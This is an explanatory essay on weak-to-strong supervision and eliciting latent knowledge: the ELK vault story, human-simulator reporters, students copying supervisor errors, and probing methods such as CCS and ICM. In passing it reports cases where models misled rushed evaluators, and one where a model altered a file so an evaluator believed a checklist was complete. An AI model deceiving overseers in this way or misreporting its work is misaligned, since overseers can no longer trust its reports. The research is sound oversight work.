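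This kind of gain has a limit. If errors are scaled so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, a teacher in this setting with an error of 0.30 reproduces the true pattern at 70% of its proper strength. The missing 30% contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the teacher's error, and stray patterns contribute the other 0.21. A perfectly timed student removes the 0.21 but can't fix the 0.09, because nothing in the labels shows that the pattern is too weak. The student's lowest possible error is therefore the square of its teacher's error. If the student would make no errors after training on correct labels, its PGR is then (0.30 − 0.09)/0.30 = 0.7. With a teacher error of 0.05, the PGR is 0.95, so a PGR close to 1 is possible with no prior knowledge.

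Medvedev and colleagues prove a slightly looser general limit, that the student's error is at least three-quarters of the square of the teacher's. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that for simple targets, stopping training at a well-chosen time reduces the student's error to the square of the teacher's, up to a constant factor. Their result relies on an approximation that they support with simulations but haven't proved for these networks.

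These students do have an advantage because the truth is among the patterns they learn quickly. This is a bit like the truth being salient to them without their already knowing it. Oliveira and Paquette show that when the truth combines patterns learned quickly with patterns learned slowly, there may be no single stopping time that suits them all, and the gain can be smaller.

A student doesn't need to be larger than its teacher to outperform it. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) give student and teacher the same features and training rule, and train both to completion. The student still does better than the teacher when the number of weak labels is in a middle range. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it learns the teacher's errors. They note that Busbridge and colleagues found a similar pattern in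 language models, where adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

A similar effect may contribute to the gains in the original experiments. Awano and Suzuki note that Burns and colleagues had to stop training early to keep students from overfitting to their weak teachers. We would expect this if some of the gain came from students not having copied all of their teachers' errors yet. The evidence for elicitation on those tasks has to come from other results, such as the finding that five examples in a prompt often worked about as well as full fine-tuning.

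A gain larger than the squared-error limit isn't necessarily a sign of prior knowledge. A student that starts near the truth can beat the limit, since it only has to avoid moving far, but the limit applies only to a particular kind of regression. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* describes a classification setting in which the teacher's labels are barely better than random guesses and the student can still end up classifying correctly. Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that the student in that setting has better input features than its teacher from the start. Such features could come from pretraining or from the model's design, and the size of the gain doesn't show which.

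## Does the student learn the truth or learn to predict its supervisor?

In most of the theorems on weak supervision, the student improves because the supervisor's mistakes are impossible for it to express, hard for it to copy, or slow for it to learn. A student that simulates its human supervisor may have none of these difficulties. It would then be wrong wherever the supervisor is wrong, regardless of what other information it has.

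### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the danger with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery no person knows how to operate. The system contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve of.

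Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The footage would look fine, but to predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so the facts people need are latent knowledge in the predictor.

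To learn those facts, developers could train a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. For example, they might let a much weaker AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice. They would hope the reporter also answers honestly about tampering that nobody can see.

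At least two reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, predicts what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

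The two reporters give the same answer wherever people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss and no label can distinguish them. If a thief takes the diamond and fools the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

### Which reporter the labels favour

If people make mistakes, a student that predicts their labels fits the training data better than one that reports the truth. If 70% of the labels on the same 1,000 programs are correct, the truthful student matches 700 of them, while a perfect predictor of the supervisor matches all 1,000. With 10,000 labels of the same quality, the gap grows from 300 labels to 3,000.

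A simulator can fit every label only if all the supervisor's mistakes are predictable. Suppose 200 of the 300 wrong labels come from a habit, such as approving any tidy program, and the other 100 are slips that could have happened on any program. A simulator can learn the habit but can't predict the slips, so it fits about 900 labels. If all 300 mistakes were slips, the best guess at the label for any program would be the true answer, so a simulator would give the same answers as a truthful student. The number of predictable mistakes is therefore how many more labels a simulator fits than a truthful student.

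Supervisors can shrink that lead by discarding every case they are unsure about. At best this produces a tie, and the outcome then depends on which reporter the model learns more easily.

Labels can also be improved by having someone who knows more than an onlooker write them. In the vault story, a person could operate the machinery, try to fool other people watching the footage, and then label the result. A simulator of an ordinary onlooker would get these labels wrong. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a simulator of a very careful onlooker, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would still match the labels. It would fail only on tricks that no human could think of, which a superhuman system might use. Giving people AI assistants extends the range of tricks they understand, but the same problem remains for tricks beyond that range.

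### How much today's students imitate

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the small supervisors made partly predictable mistakes, and their students learned to repeat some of them. In reward modelling with a large gap between the two models, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the training data. Memorising individual examples can't explain the fall, because the student had not seen any example twice. It was apparently learning the supervisor's pattern of errors. Stopping each run when accuracy peaked, which requires correct labels, raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 points on the NLP tasks.

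The researchers also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor 70% of the time. If they agree 80% of the time, they must make the same mistake on at least 10% of all questions. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at every model size.

Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. This was surprising because larger models have more capacity to copy those errors. The confidence loss reduced copying further. In a few settings, the student matched the truth more often than it matched its supervisor.

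The gains also depended on how easy the errors were to predict. In the probing test on science questions, students gained almost nothing from supervisors whose mistakes they could reproduce, but a lot from supervisors with random errors at the same rate. In a third version, Burns and colleagues took a supervisor with reproducible mistakes and flipped some of its labels at random. The student's accuracy ended up close to the supervisor's before the flipping. The student seems to have removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, recovering the supervisor's original labels rather than the correct answers.

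Full fine-tuning gave similar results. Students overfitted much faster when the researchers put all the errors on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, than when they used a weak model's natural errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed real gains.

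The added sentence can't have removed any of the students' knowledge of science or ethics. It gave them an easier way to fit the labels, and most of the elicitation disappeared. This is strong evidence that having the knowledge is not enough for weak labels to bring it out. It is weaker evidence about how often weak labels will fail this way, since a human supervisor's verdict doesn't normally come attached to the question, and a future model would have to work it out for itself.

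### What a student inherits

As in the misfit bound, a student that takes weighted sums of fixed features copies only the errors it can express. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) applies this to choosing supervisors. It describes two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can express the supervisor's largest errors.

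A developer who chooses supervisors by their accuracy can therefore choose badly, because a supervisor with large errors that the student can't express may be a better teacher than a more accurate one whose errors the student copies in full. Li and Cai prove that when several supervisors are combined, weighting them by their own errors can make the part of the student's error that depends on the weighting arbitrarily larger than it would be under the best weighting.

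They also show why a developer can't detect this without correct labels. In a simplified version of one of their examples, each input is three coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can't express *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*.

- If the truth is ½*u* + *v*, the student has dropped something the supervisor had right. Its squared error is 4.25, and the supervisor's is 3.25.
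- If the truth is −½*u* − *v*, the student has dropped a mistake. Its squared error is 8.25, and the supervisor's is 11.25.

The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the trained student can be identical whether or not the student improved on its supervisor, so no amount of unlabelled data can show whether it did.

Correct labels can show whether the student has learned the truth or learned to predict its supervisor, and it may not take many. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 were enough to decide whether training the student had helped when there was effectively one comparison to make, and about 750 were enough when there were 256 independent comparisons. But labels drawn at random can miss rare cases. If tampering occurs in one case out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none. Correct labels may not exist for tampering that no person can recognise.

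These results hold for squared error and a linear student, and the experiments use only synthetic data. They also seem to conflict with what Burns and colleagues found. A student with more features can express more of its supervisor's mistakes, yet their larger students copied fewer. This is probably because they fine-tuned on limited data, so the outcome depended on which errors a student learned quickly rather than which it could eventually express. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not easily fit the errors of smaller pretrained models. A small language model's mistakes may be almost arbitrary in terms of a large one's features.

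### When the supervisor is a person

Such a model can probably predict human mistakes, because pretraining on human text largely trains it to predict what people will say, including their misconceptions and the arguments that mislead them. The students in the 2023 experiments were not pretrained to predict their supervisors in this way, so the finding that larger students agreed less with supervisor errors is weak evidence about human supervision. With human supervisors the trend could reverse, because larger models are usually better at predicting people. Burns and colleagues warn that this difference between human and model supervisors may inflate today's results.

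A more capable model has a better model of people, but it also represents the truth better, so it won't necessarily learn to simulate its human supervisors. On an unfamiliar question, it may be harder to predict what a tired reviewer would say than to work out the answer.

Some evidence comes from systems trained on people's approval. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an experiment from 2017 in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes thought the hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré also cite experiments from 2024 in which language models misled people who had little time or expertise, so that they overrated the models' answers to questions and their programs. In another, a model changed a file without its evaluator noticing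 and so convinced the evaluator that a checklist was complete. (That evaluator was artificial.)

These cases show that training on approval rewards whatever evaluators believe is good, and that models find behaviour that exploits evaluators' mistakes. They don't show that the models had become human simulators. A system can discover by trial and error that a certain pose or style of answer scores well, without predicting what its raters will think. A model that produces misleading work might also still represent the truth about that work, and a suitable question might get the model to report it.

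### Penalising imitation

If labels can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, another feature of training might. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might make training favor the translator, and for each they look for a model that would defeat it.

The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to connect the predictor's concepts to human ones, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. But the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor grows and its concepts move further from human ones. The simulator doesn't, so for a large enough predictor it is the simpler of the two.

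A penalty on computing time is more promising. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed about the diamond, while the simulator has to infer this from the footage again, as a person would. The penalty favours the translator only if the training cases require hard enough reasoning, and nobody has shown how to construct such cases. Christiano and colleagues leave the approach open for further research.

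Another idea is to penalise a reporter for waiting until the predictor has produced its final footage, since the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has established what happened to the diamond. A counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the thief will take it. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "safe" based on what people will believe, without waiting to learn what happens to the diamond.

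Developers could also compare answers across many similar cases and be suspicious of a reporter that mentions tampering exactly when a person could have seen it. But a more elaborate simulator could predict these checks and give answers that pass them. *ELK prize results* describes a related proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the translator, unlike the simulator, answers differently when the footage is faked. But a reporter could earn that reward by randomising its answers.

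A single conceivable model is enough to defeat a proposal under these rules, so the counterexamples show that none of the penalties is guaranteed to work. They don't show whether training would actually produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they consider it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that some method works even in the worst case.

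The confidence loss is the best-tested measure against imitation, and it largely failed when the supervisor was trivial to imitate. Burns and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the weak labels. This made the students worse at simulating their supervisor, especially early in training, but no more accurate in the end. Standard ways to limit how closely a model fits its training data, such as stronger weight decay and dropout, brought no significant improvement either. The researchers note that these techniques could matter more when the student can fit the weak labels well, as we should expect with human supervisors.

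### Modelling what the supervisor believed

Lang and Forré instead accept that people will be wrong about what an AI system did, and try to interpret their feedback correctly anyway. If raters approved of the robot hand because they thought it was holding the ball, their approval is evidence that they value holding the ball. Developers who know what the raters believed can treat the feedback as a judgment of what the raters thought happened rather than what the hand did.

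In their mathematical model, a person cares about a fixed set of features and adds up the value of each one, weighted by how strongly they believe it is present. Applied to the vault, suppose a person gives the diamond's presence a value of +1 and camera tampering a value of −10, but developers don't know these numbers. They have feedback on two pieces of footage:

- The first follows a perfectly hidden theft. The person believes that the diamond is there and that nobody touched the camera, and gives a score of 1. Developers who know this can infer that the diamond's presence is worth 1.
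- In the second, the diamond is there and someone has clumsily tampered with the camera. The person notices and gives a score of −9, so tampering must be worth −9 − 1 = −10.

Developers can work out that the hidden theft, with no diamond and a rigged camera, deserves −10, even though the person scored it 1. Without the second footage, they could not have determined the value of tampering. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that people believe they have seen linearly span all the combinations that can occur. People can be wrong about every hidden theft, as long as they sometimes see something they recognise as tampering.

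The other conditions are harder to meet. The basic result assumes that developers know everything about how the person produces feedback except the person's values. They must know which features the person cares about, what the person believed each time, and which features were really present. Lang and Forré admit that nobody has even a list of a person's features, so they also prove that a substitute model can be good enough. It must satisfy the same covering condition, and a linear map must translate its features into the human ones in a way that agrees with what the person believed. They suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, a preliminary proposal that they have not tested.

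A model that predicts people well would help here, because it could estimate what the supervisor believed. But to correct the score for the hidden theft, developers also have to know that the diamond was gone, which still requires something like the direct translator.

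## What happens when truth is not the most salient feature?

Besides whether a text is correct, a language model represents its tone, style and political slant, and what the supervisor would say about it. Training may pick up any of these features more readily than correctness. Researchers can't yet measure directly how readily training picks up a feature, so they mostly infer it from the results of trying to elicit the truth.

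### Two early attempts at a measurement

Burns and colleagues suggested that a concept might count as salient if a linear probe can read it from the frozen model. By that standard, the correct answers were only moderately salient in their 2023 experiments, where the probe averaged 72% accuracy and full fine-tuning averaged 82%. They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training a new probe on correct labels. The new probe averaged 78%, closing 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning. It was also noticeably more accurate than a student trained only on the weak labels.

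So training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read, including some that the student got wrong. Burns and colleagues compare this with earlier research in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but still had a surprisingly clear internal representation of the intended concept. This is encouraging because a student that has copied its supervisor's mistakes may still represent the better answer internally. But the second step needs correct labels, so it can't be repeated on work that people can't check. It also measures only how well a probe can read a concept that someone has already labelled, and weak labels might still select a different concept.

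The other attempt was the extra round of training on conversation text that raised PGR in reward modelling. The researchers tried it because an older language model trained on online reviews had learned to represent sentiment very clearly. PGR reached roughly 30–40% when they also stopped training at the ideal moment, which again requires correct labels. The conversations included the replies that raters had ranked worst, so in principle they contained no information about preferences. However, some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, and the student could have learned from those what a good reply looks like. The researchers attribute the gain to greater salience, but they measured only the student's scores.

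### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method that Burns and colleagues published in 2022, relies on the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false. It turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and collects the model's activations on both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, because otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word. Then it fits a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities *p⁺* and *p⁻* of being true, and minimises the sum over all questions of

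$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when one of them is 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to behave this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the question can. Suppose half the questions end in the word "Banana" and half in "Shed". A probe that outputs *p⁺* = 1 and *p⁻* = 0 for every Banana question, and the reverse for every Shed question, has a loss of zero, the same as a probe that tracks the truth.

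The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews, then trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. CCS was good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones until the words were added, when its accuracy fell to 50%. Many of the 50 CCS probes, trained from different random starting points, instead separated Banana from Shed perfectly. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, also picked out the random words.

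Ordinary probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so a linear probe could still read the information about the reviews. The label-free methods nevertheless found something else. This is a serious problem for using linear readability as a measure of salience.

A second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion but not the review's actual sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the effect was as clear. The researchers say they don't know whether the probes tracked her opinion itself. A probe could get the same result by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word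 at the end of the prompt.

In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always getting companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not give her opinion on the new text. When the new text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while PCA mostly gave the correct one.

CCS and PCA usually made more similar predictions than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would. Since PCA ignores logical consistency, CCS's consistency requirement seems to contribute little, and both methods seem to find whatever is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues expect methods with stricter consistency requirements to have the same problem, because the beliefs of a simulated person are consistent too. Collin Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so that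 researchers could list and test each one. Farquhar and colleagues think there will be many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

### Quirky models

The results are better when researchers have some labels they trust. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob takes the largest city in a region to be its capital, and in arithmetic he accepts sums whose first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

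On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to output, so a probe trained on them could learn to track either one. When the model was answering as Bob, probes in the middle layers mostly still tracked the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer instead. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested only on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

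(These percentages use AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the harder test, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79.)

The label-free methods did worse. CCS and a PCA-based method each recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions. Their designers meant them to be fitted on all the data, but when Bob's prompts were included, CCS recovered only 15% and the PCA-based method 36%. The mixed data probably contain more features that compete with truth, including which of the two names appears.

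The wording of the prompt also mattered. With Mistral 7B, the PCA-based method's recovery fell to slightly below zero when the prompt templates varied, but it was 67% when the same varied prompts all ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar effect on a test of common misconceptions. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the label-free methods more accurate. Only the prompt had changed, so salience must depend partly on the prompt. Someone without correct labels could not tell which prompt was best.

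Quirky models are a fairly easy test. Their fine-tuning rewarded correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, which may have made the truth easier to find than in a model without such training. Still, they show that a model can output a falsehood while representing the correct answer, and that labels from easy, trusted cases can be used to find that answer.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

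Logical consistency rules out too few features, so a newer method adds a stronger requirement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another.

Suppose the task is to judge which of two actions is more harmless, and there are four claims to label:

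- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Exactly one of the first two claims and exactly one of the last two must be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. If the prompt contains "honesty is more harmless than lying: true", the model will also predict "true" for "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating", because both fit its concept of harmlessness. The labels false, true, false, true therefore predict one another well, while labels that rated both honesty and cheating as more harmless would not.

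For a set of labels *D*, ICM calculates the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) - I(D)$$

The sum is higher when the model can predict each label *y_i* from all the others, and *I(D)* counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. The weight α usually starts at 50. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

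1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label. Put the other labelled examples in the prompt and take the answer the model thinks most likely.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination for the pair and choose the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

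In the last step, the probability of keeping a change that lowers the score by Δ is e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature *T* starts at 10 and gradually falls. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the start and a 14% chance when *T* reaches 1. Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck with a poor set of labels. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions dropped only moderately. The finished labels are used as training data or as examples in a prompt.

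ICM did much better than CCS. On questions about common misconceptions, a Llama model fine-tuned on ICM's labels scored 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for correct labels and 63.0% for the best CCS probe. Wen and colleagues also made labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and models did substantially worse when prompted with these. With weak supervisors, by contrast, random errors did less harm than systematic ones. ICM's errors come from the model's own understanding of the task, so its labels probably still fit a single concept in the model.

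The most relevant result for supervising superhuman models comes from a task that people do badly. Wen and colleagues took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be by the man. People chose correctly about 60% of the time. ICM reached 79.7% without any labels, and training on correct labels reached 80.5%. So the model was capable of doing much better than the people in the study, and ICM elicited nearly as much of that ability as correct labels did.

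This is decent evidence for the optimists' second premise, because the model had the concept in a form that training could elicit, even though the people in the study could barely apply it. It is less informative about weak labels. The human labels that Wen and colleagues tried as prompt examples were only 53.8% accurate, so close to chance that they could hardly indicate which concept was meant. The prompt also names the concept outright, and "written by a man" is an ordinary human category.

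*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that correct labels improved a model more than label-free methods did when training used about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000. The likely reason is that a larger fine-tuning run with correct labels teaches the model something new, which label-free methods can't do.

### The poems about the sun

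Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, so they concluded that it can't elicit concepts that aren't salient to the model.

Any modern language model can easily detect whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in the poems or the instruction indicated that the researchers preferred the ones that did. Both would have been the same if the researchers had preferred poems without the sun, so no label-free method could beat chance on both versions of the task. Anthropic's summary of the work calls the criterion an "idiosyncratic preference".

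So the experiment tests an unstated preference, not hidden knowledge. Weak labels would probably be enough to teach it, since even a careless supervisor's choices would soon show that the sun mattered. The pessimists worry about a different case, in which people say exactly what they want and the model knows the answer, but training brings out something else.

### Asking for the truth and getting something else

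Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built tests much closer to that case. For the tests of salience they used Llama 3.1 8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters, and compared several ways of getting it to judge whether claims are true:

- Prompting methods, with no examples or with examples that the model had labelled itself over several rounds. The second kind is a cheaper relative of ICM, and it produces labels of similar accuracy.
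- Label-free probes, including CCS and PCA.
- Easy-to-hard probes, which the researchers trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applied to the harder task.

The main test used school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers added a cue to one solution per problem, chosen at random. In the sycophancy version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given that solution's answer. In the other versions, the chosen solution had extra punctuation, or was in the past or future tense.

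Adding the professor's opinion to the prompt lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. With extra punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their accuracy on the original problems, and with the change of tense, most stayed within 2 points. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Burns and colleagues saw a much larger loss when they put the supervisor's verdict into every question, but they were also training their students on labels that matched the verdict. Canavan and colleagues used no labels that rewarded agreement with the professor.

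Salience may not explain all of the drop in the sycophancy result. A professor's opinion is normally good evidence about a maths answer, and a model can't tell from a single prompt that this professor is right only half the time. A model trying to find the correct answer might therefore sensibly give the opinion some weight. A supervisor who wanted the model's independent judgment would still be no better off.

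The second test used political statements, each labeled as factually correct or incorrect and as left- or right-leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, all the methods gave answers that matched leaning better than correctness. When it asked about factual correctness, nearly all of them still matched leaning better. A test on comments from news sites had a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

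This closely resembles the pessimists' case, but missing knowledge could also explain the failure. Political leaning is usually obvious from a statement's wording, while checking a claim takes specific facts that a model with 8 billion parameters may not have. If those facts were missing, making truth more salient wouldn't have helped. The maths test is less open to this explanation, because the same methods did better on the same problems without the professor.

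### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Most tests of these methods use data that is half true and half false. Real supervision often involves looking for rare failures, so Canavan and colleagues also tried to separate safe sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malicious software. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which never used the unbalanced data, had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. It is striking that a probe trained on comparisons between numbers could recognise malicious commands at all. This is a point in favour of the optimists' fourth premise, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

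Unbalanced data causes trouble partly because of how CCS prepares its contrast pairs. If every claim in the training set is correct, the "Yes" text is always true and the "No" text is always false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. As this predicts, probes trained on all-correct maths solutions did significantly worse. Training on all-incorrect solutions should cause the same problem, but those probes did about as well as probes trained on balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

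They also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores and only the maths extreme ones. The researchers measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths, where 50% means that a method was as confident about the opinions as about the maths. Every method without correct labels for the mixed task stayed below 60%, even though some judged the maths well. This would make it hard for people supervising a superhuman model to tell what it does and doesn't know.

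### Partial remedies

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a possible remedy: when preparing the probe's data, group similar contrast pairs and subtract each group's average from its members, to remove whatever distinguishes the groups. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the maths problems that included the professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement.

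The researchers had more hope for two other ideas. The first was to combine many probes, up to 256, in case truth was salient but not the most salient feature. The second was to add a few easy, correctly labelled examples to a label-free method to rule out features irrelevant to truth. Both ideas helped in some tests, but neither worked reliably across them. Combinations of PCA probes were the only methods that matched factual accuracy better than political leaning when the prompt asked for accuracy. But someone with no correct labels couldn't tell which combination to trust.

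These experiments didn't include fine-tuning on weak labels, or ICM itself, so they are only indirect evidence about weak-to-strong students. Weak labels provide information that label-free methods lack, and they could correct a bad choice of feature if they are right more often than not on the disputed cases. But Shrivastava and colleagues point out that some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong. A label-free method may find these beliefs because they are consistent and salient, and weak labels may reflect them because the people writing the labels share them.

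### A circular definition

Wen and colleagues expected ICM to fail on the poems, because they had chosen a preference that the model couldn't guess. But claims about salience in this research are often explanations after the fact. Canavan and colleagues, for example, conclude that political leaning is more salient than factual accuracy because most methods found leaning. If "salient" only means "what the method found", then "elicitation works when the truth is salient" is true by definition, and a supervisor can't use it to predict whether elicitation will work on the next task. An optimist could also explain away any failed experiment by saying that the answer was in the model but wasn't salient enough.

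To avoid this, researchers would have to measure salience before they try to elicit anything. Linear readability is not a good measure of salience, because probes trained with correct labels could read the sentiment of film reviews that CCS sorted by the random words "Banana" and "Shed". The share of variation in the activations that a feature accounts for is a better measure. In Farquhar and colleagues' plots, the split between the random words was more prominent than the split by sentiment, and the methods found the random words. But PCA is designed to find the directions of greatest variation, so its result is unsurprising, and measuring truth's share would require correct labels to know which activations to compare.

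For Llama 3.1 8B, a professor's opinion did more damage than punctuation, and punctuation did more than tense. If the same ranking predicted which cues would mislead a different model, or a student model fine-tuned on weak labels, salience would explain something beyond the result itself.

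## How much of today's gain depends on what pretraining already showed the model?

Most of the evidence for elicitation comes from subjects such as film reviews, school maths and political claims, which people had written about at length before anyone tested whether a language model could judge them. This evidence may therefore suffer from pretraining leakage, which is the presence in the pretraining data of the knowledge that an experiment claims to elicit from weak labels. Eliciting good performance with weak labels is easier if the student's pretraining data included examples of people doing the task well. The data contains no such examples for questions that only a superhuman model could settle, because nobody has written down the answers.

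### What the models had read

Burns and colleagues list pretraining exposure as a weakness of their own experiments. They think it highly likely that the GPT-4 family's pretraining data contain simple science questions like the ones in their tests, and that the data may also cover many of the other tasks indirectly, for example through internet forums.

The researchers could be more specific about chess. The pretraining data included games written as lists of moves, all between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. The researchers presented each puzzle in the same notation, as the moves leading up to the position, so a model could solve it by continuing a familiar kind of text. But training on these games is not the same as training on the solutions, because a puzzle requires the best move and the games record only what people played.

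Leakage therefore comes in degrees. The pretraining data may contain the answer itself, or only many examples of people answering similar questions. Even those examples should make elicitation easier. If people have often posted short programs followed by correct remarks on whether they work, pretraining has already taught the model to turn its internal information about a program into a verdict, and training on weak labels only has to bring out that behavior. No one has written a correct review of a million-line program that people can't follow. A model might still represent internally whether such a program works, but pretraining would not have taught it to report this, so training on weak labels would have to teach it that too.

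### Prompting and chess

If pretraining supplied most of what the students needed, a good prompt should do nearly as well as training. Burns and colleagues found that it did for the largest models when they tried five-example prompts on seven NLP tasks. The instructions were a sentence or two long. For example, one told the model to respond with 1 if the answer to a science question was correct and 0 otherwise. Most of the smaller models did badly with such prompts, with or without the examples.

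The researchers also put the weak supervisor's labels on the five examples. This lowered accuracy, but the largest students still did about as well as or better than students fine-tuned on weak labels. Only fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally beat them. If five flawed labels work as well as a whole training set of them, the students probably learned little from the training set. This is some of the best evidence in the original paper that the gains on those tasks came from elicitation.

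Leakage would also produce this. A prompt works by making the model treat its input as the start of a kind of text it has seen before, and Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, though they did not test this. If they are right, the prompting results exaggerate how easy it will be to elicit superhuman knowledge, and do so more than the fine-tuning results.

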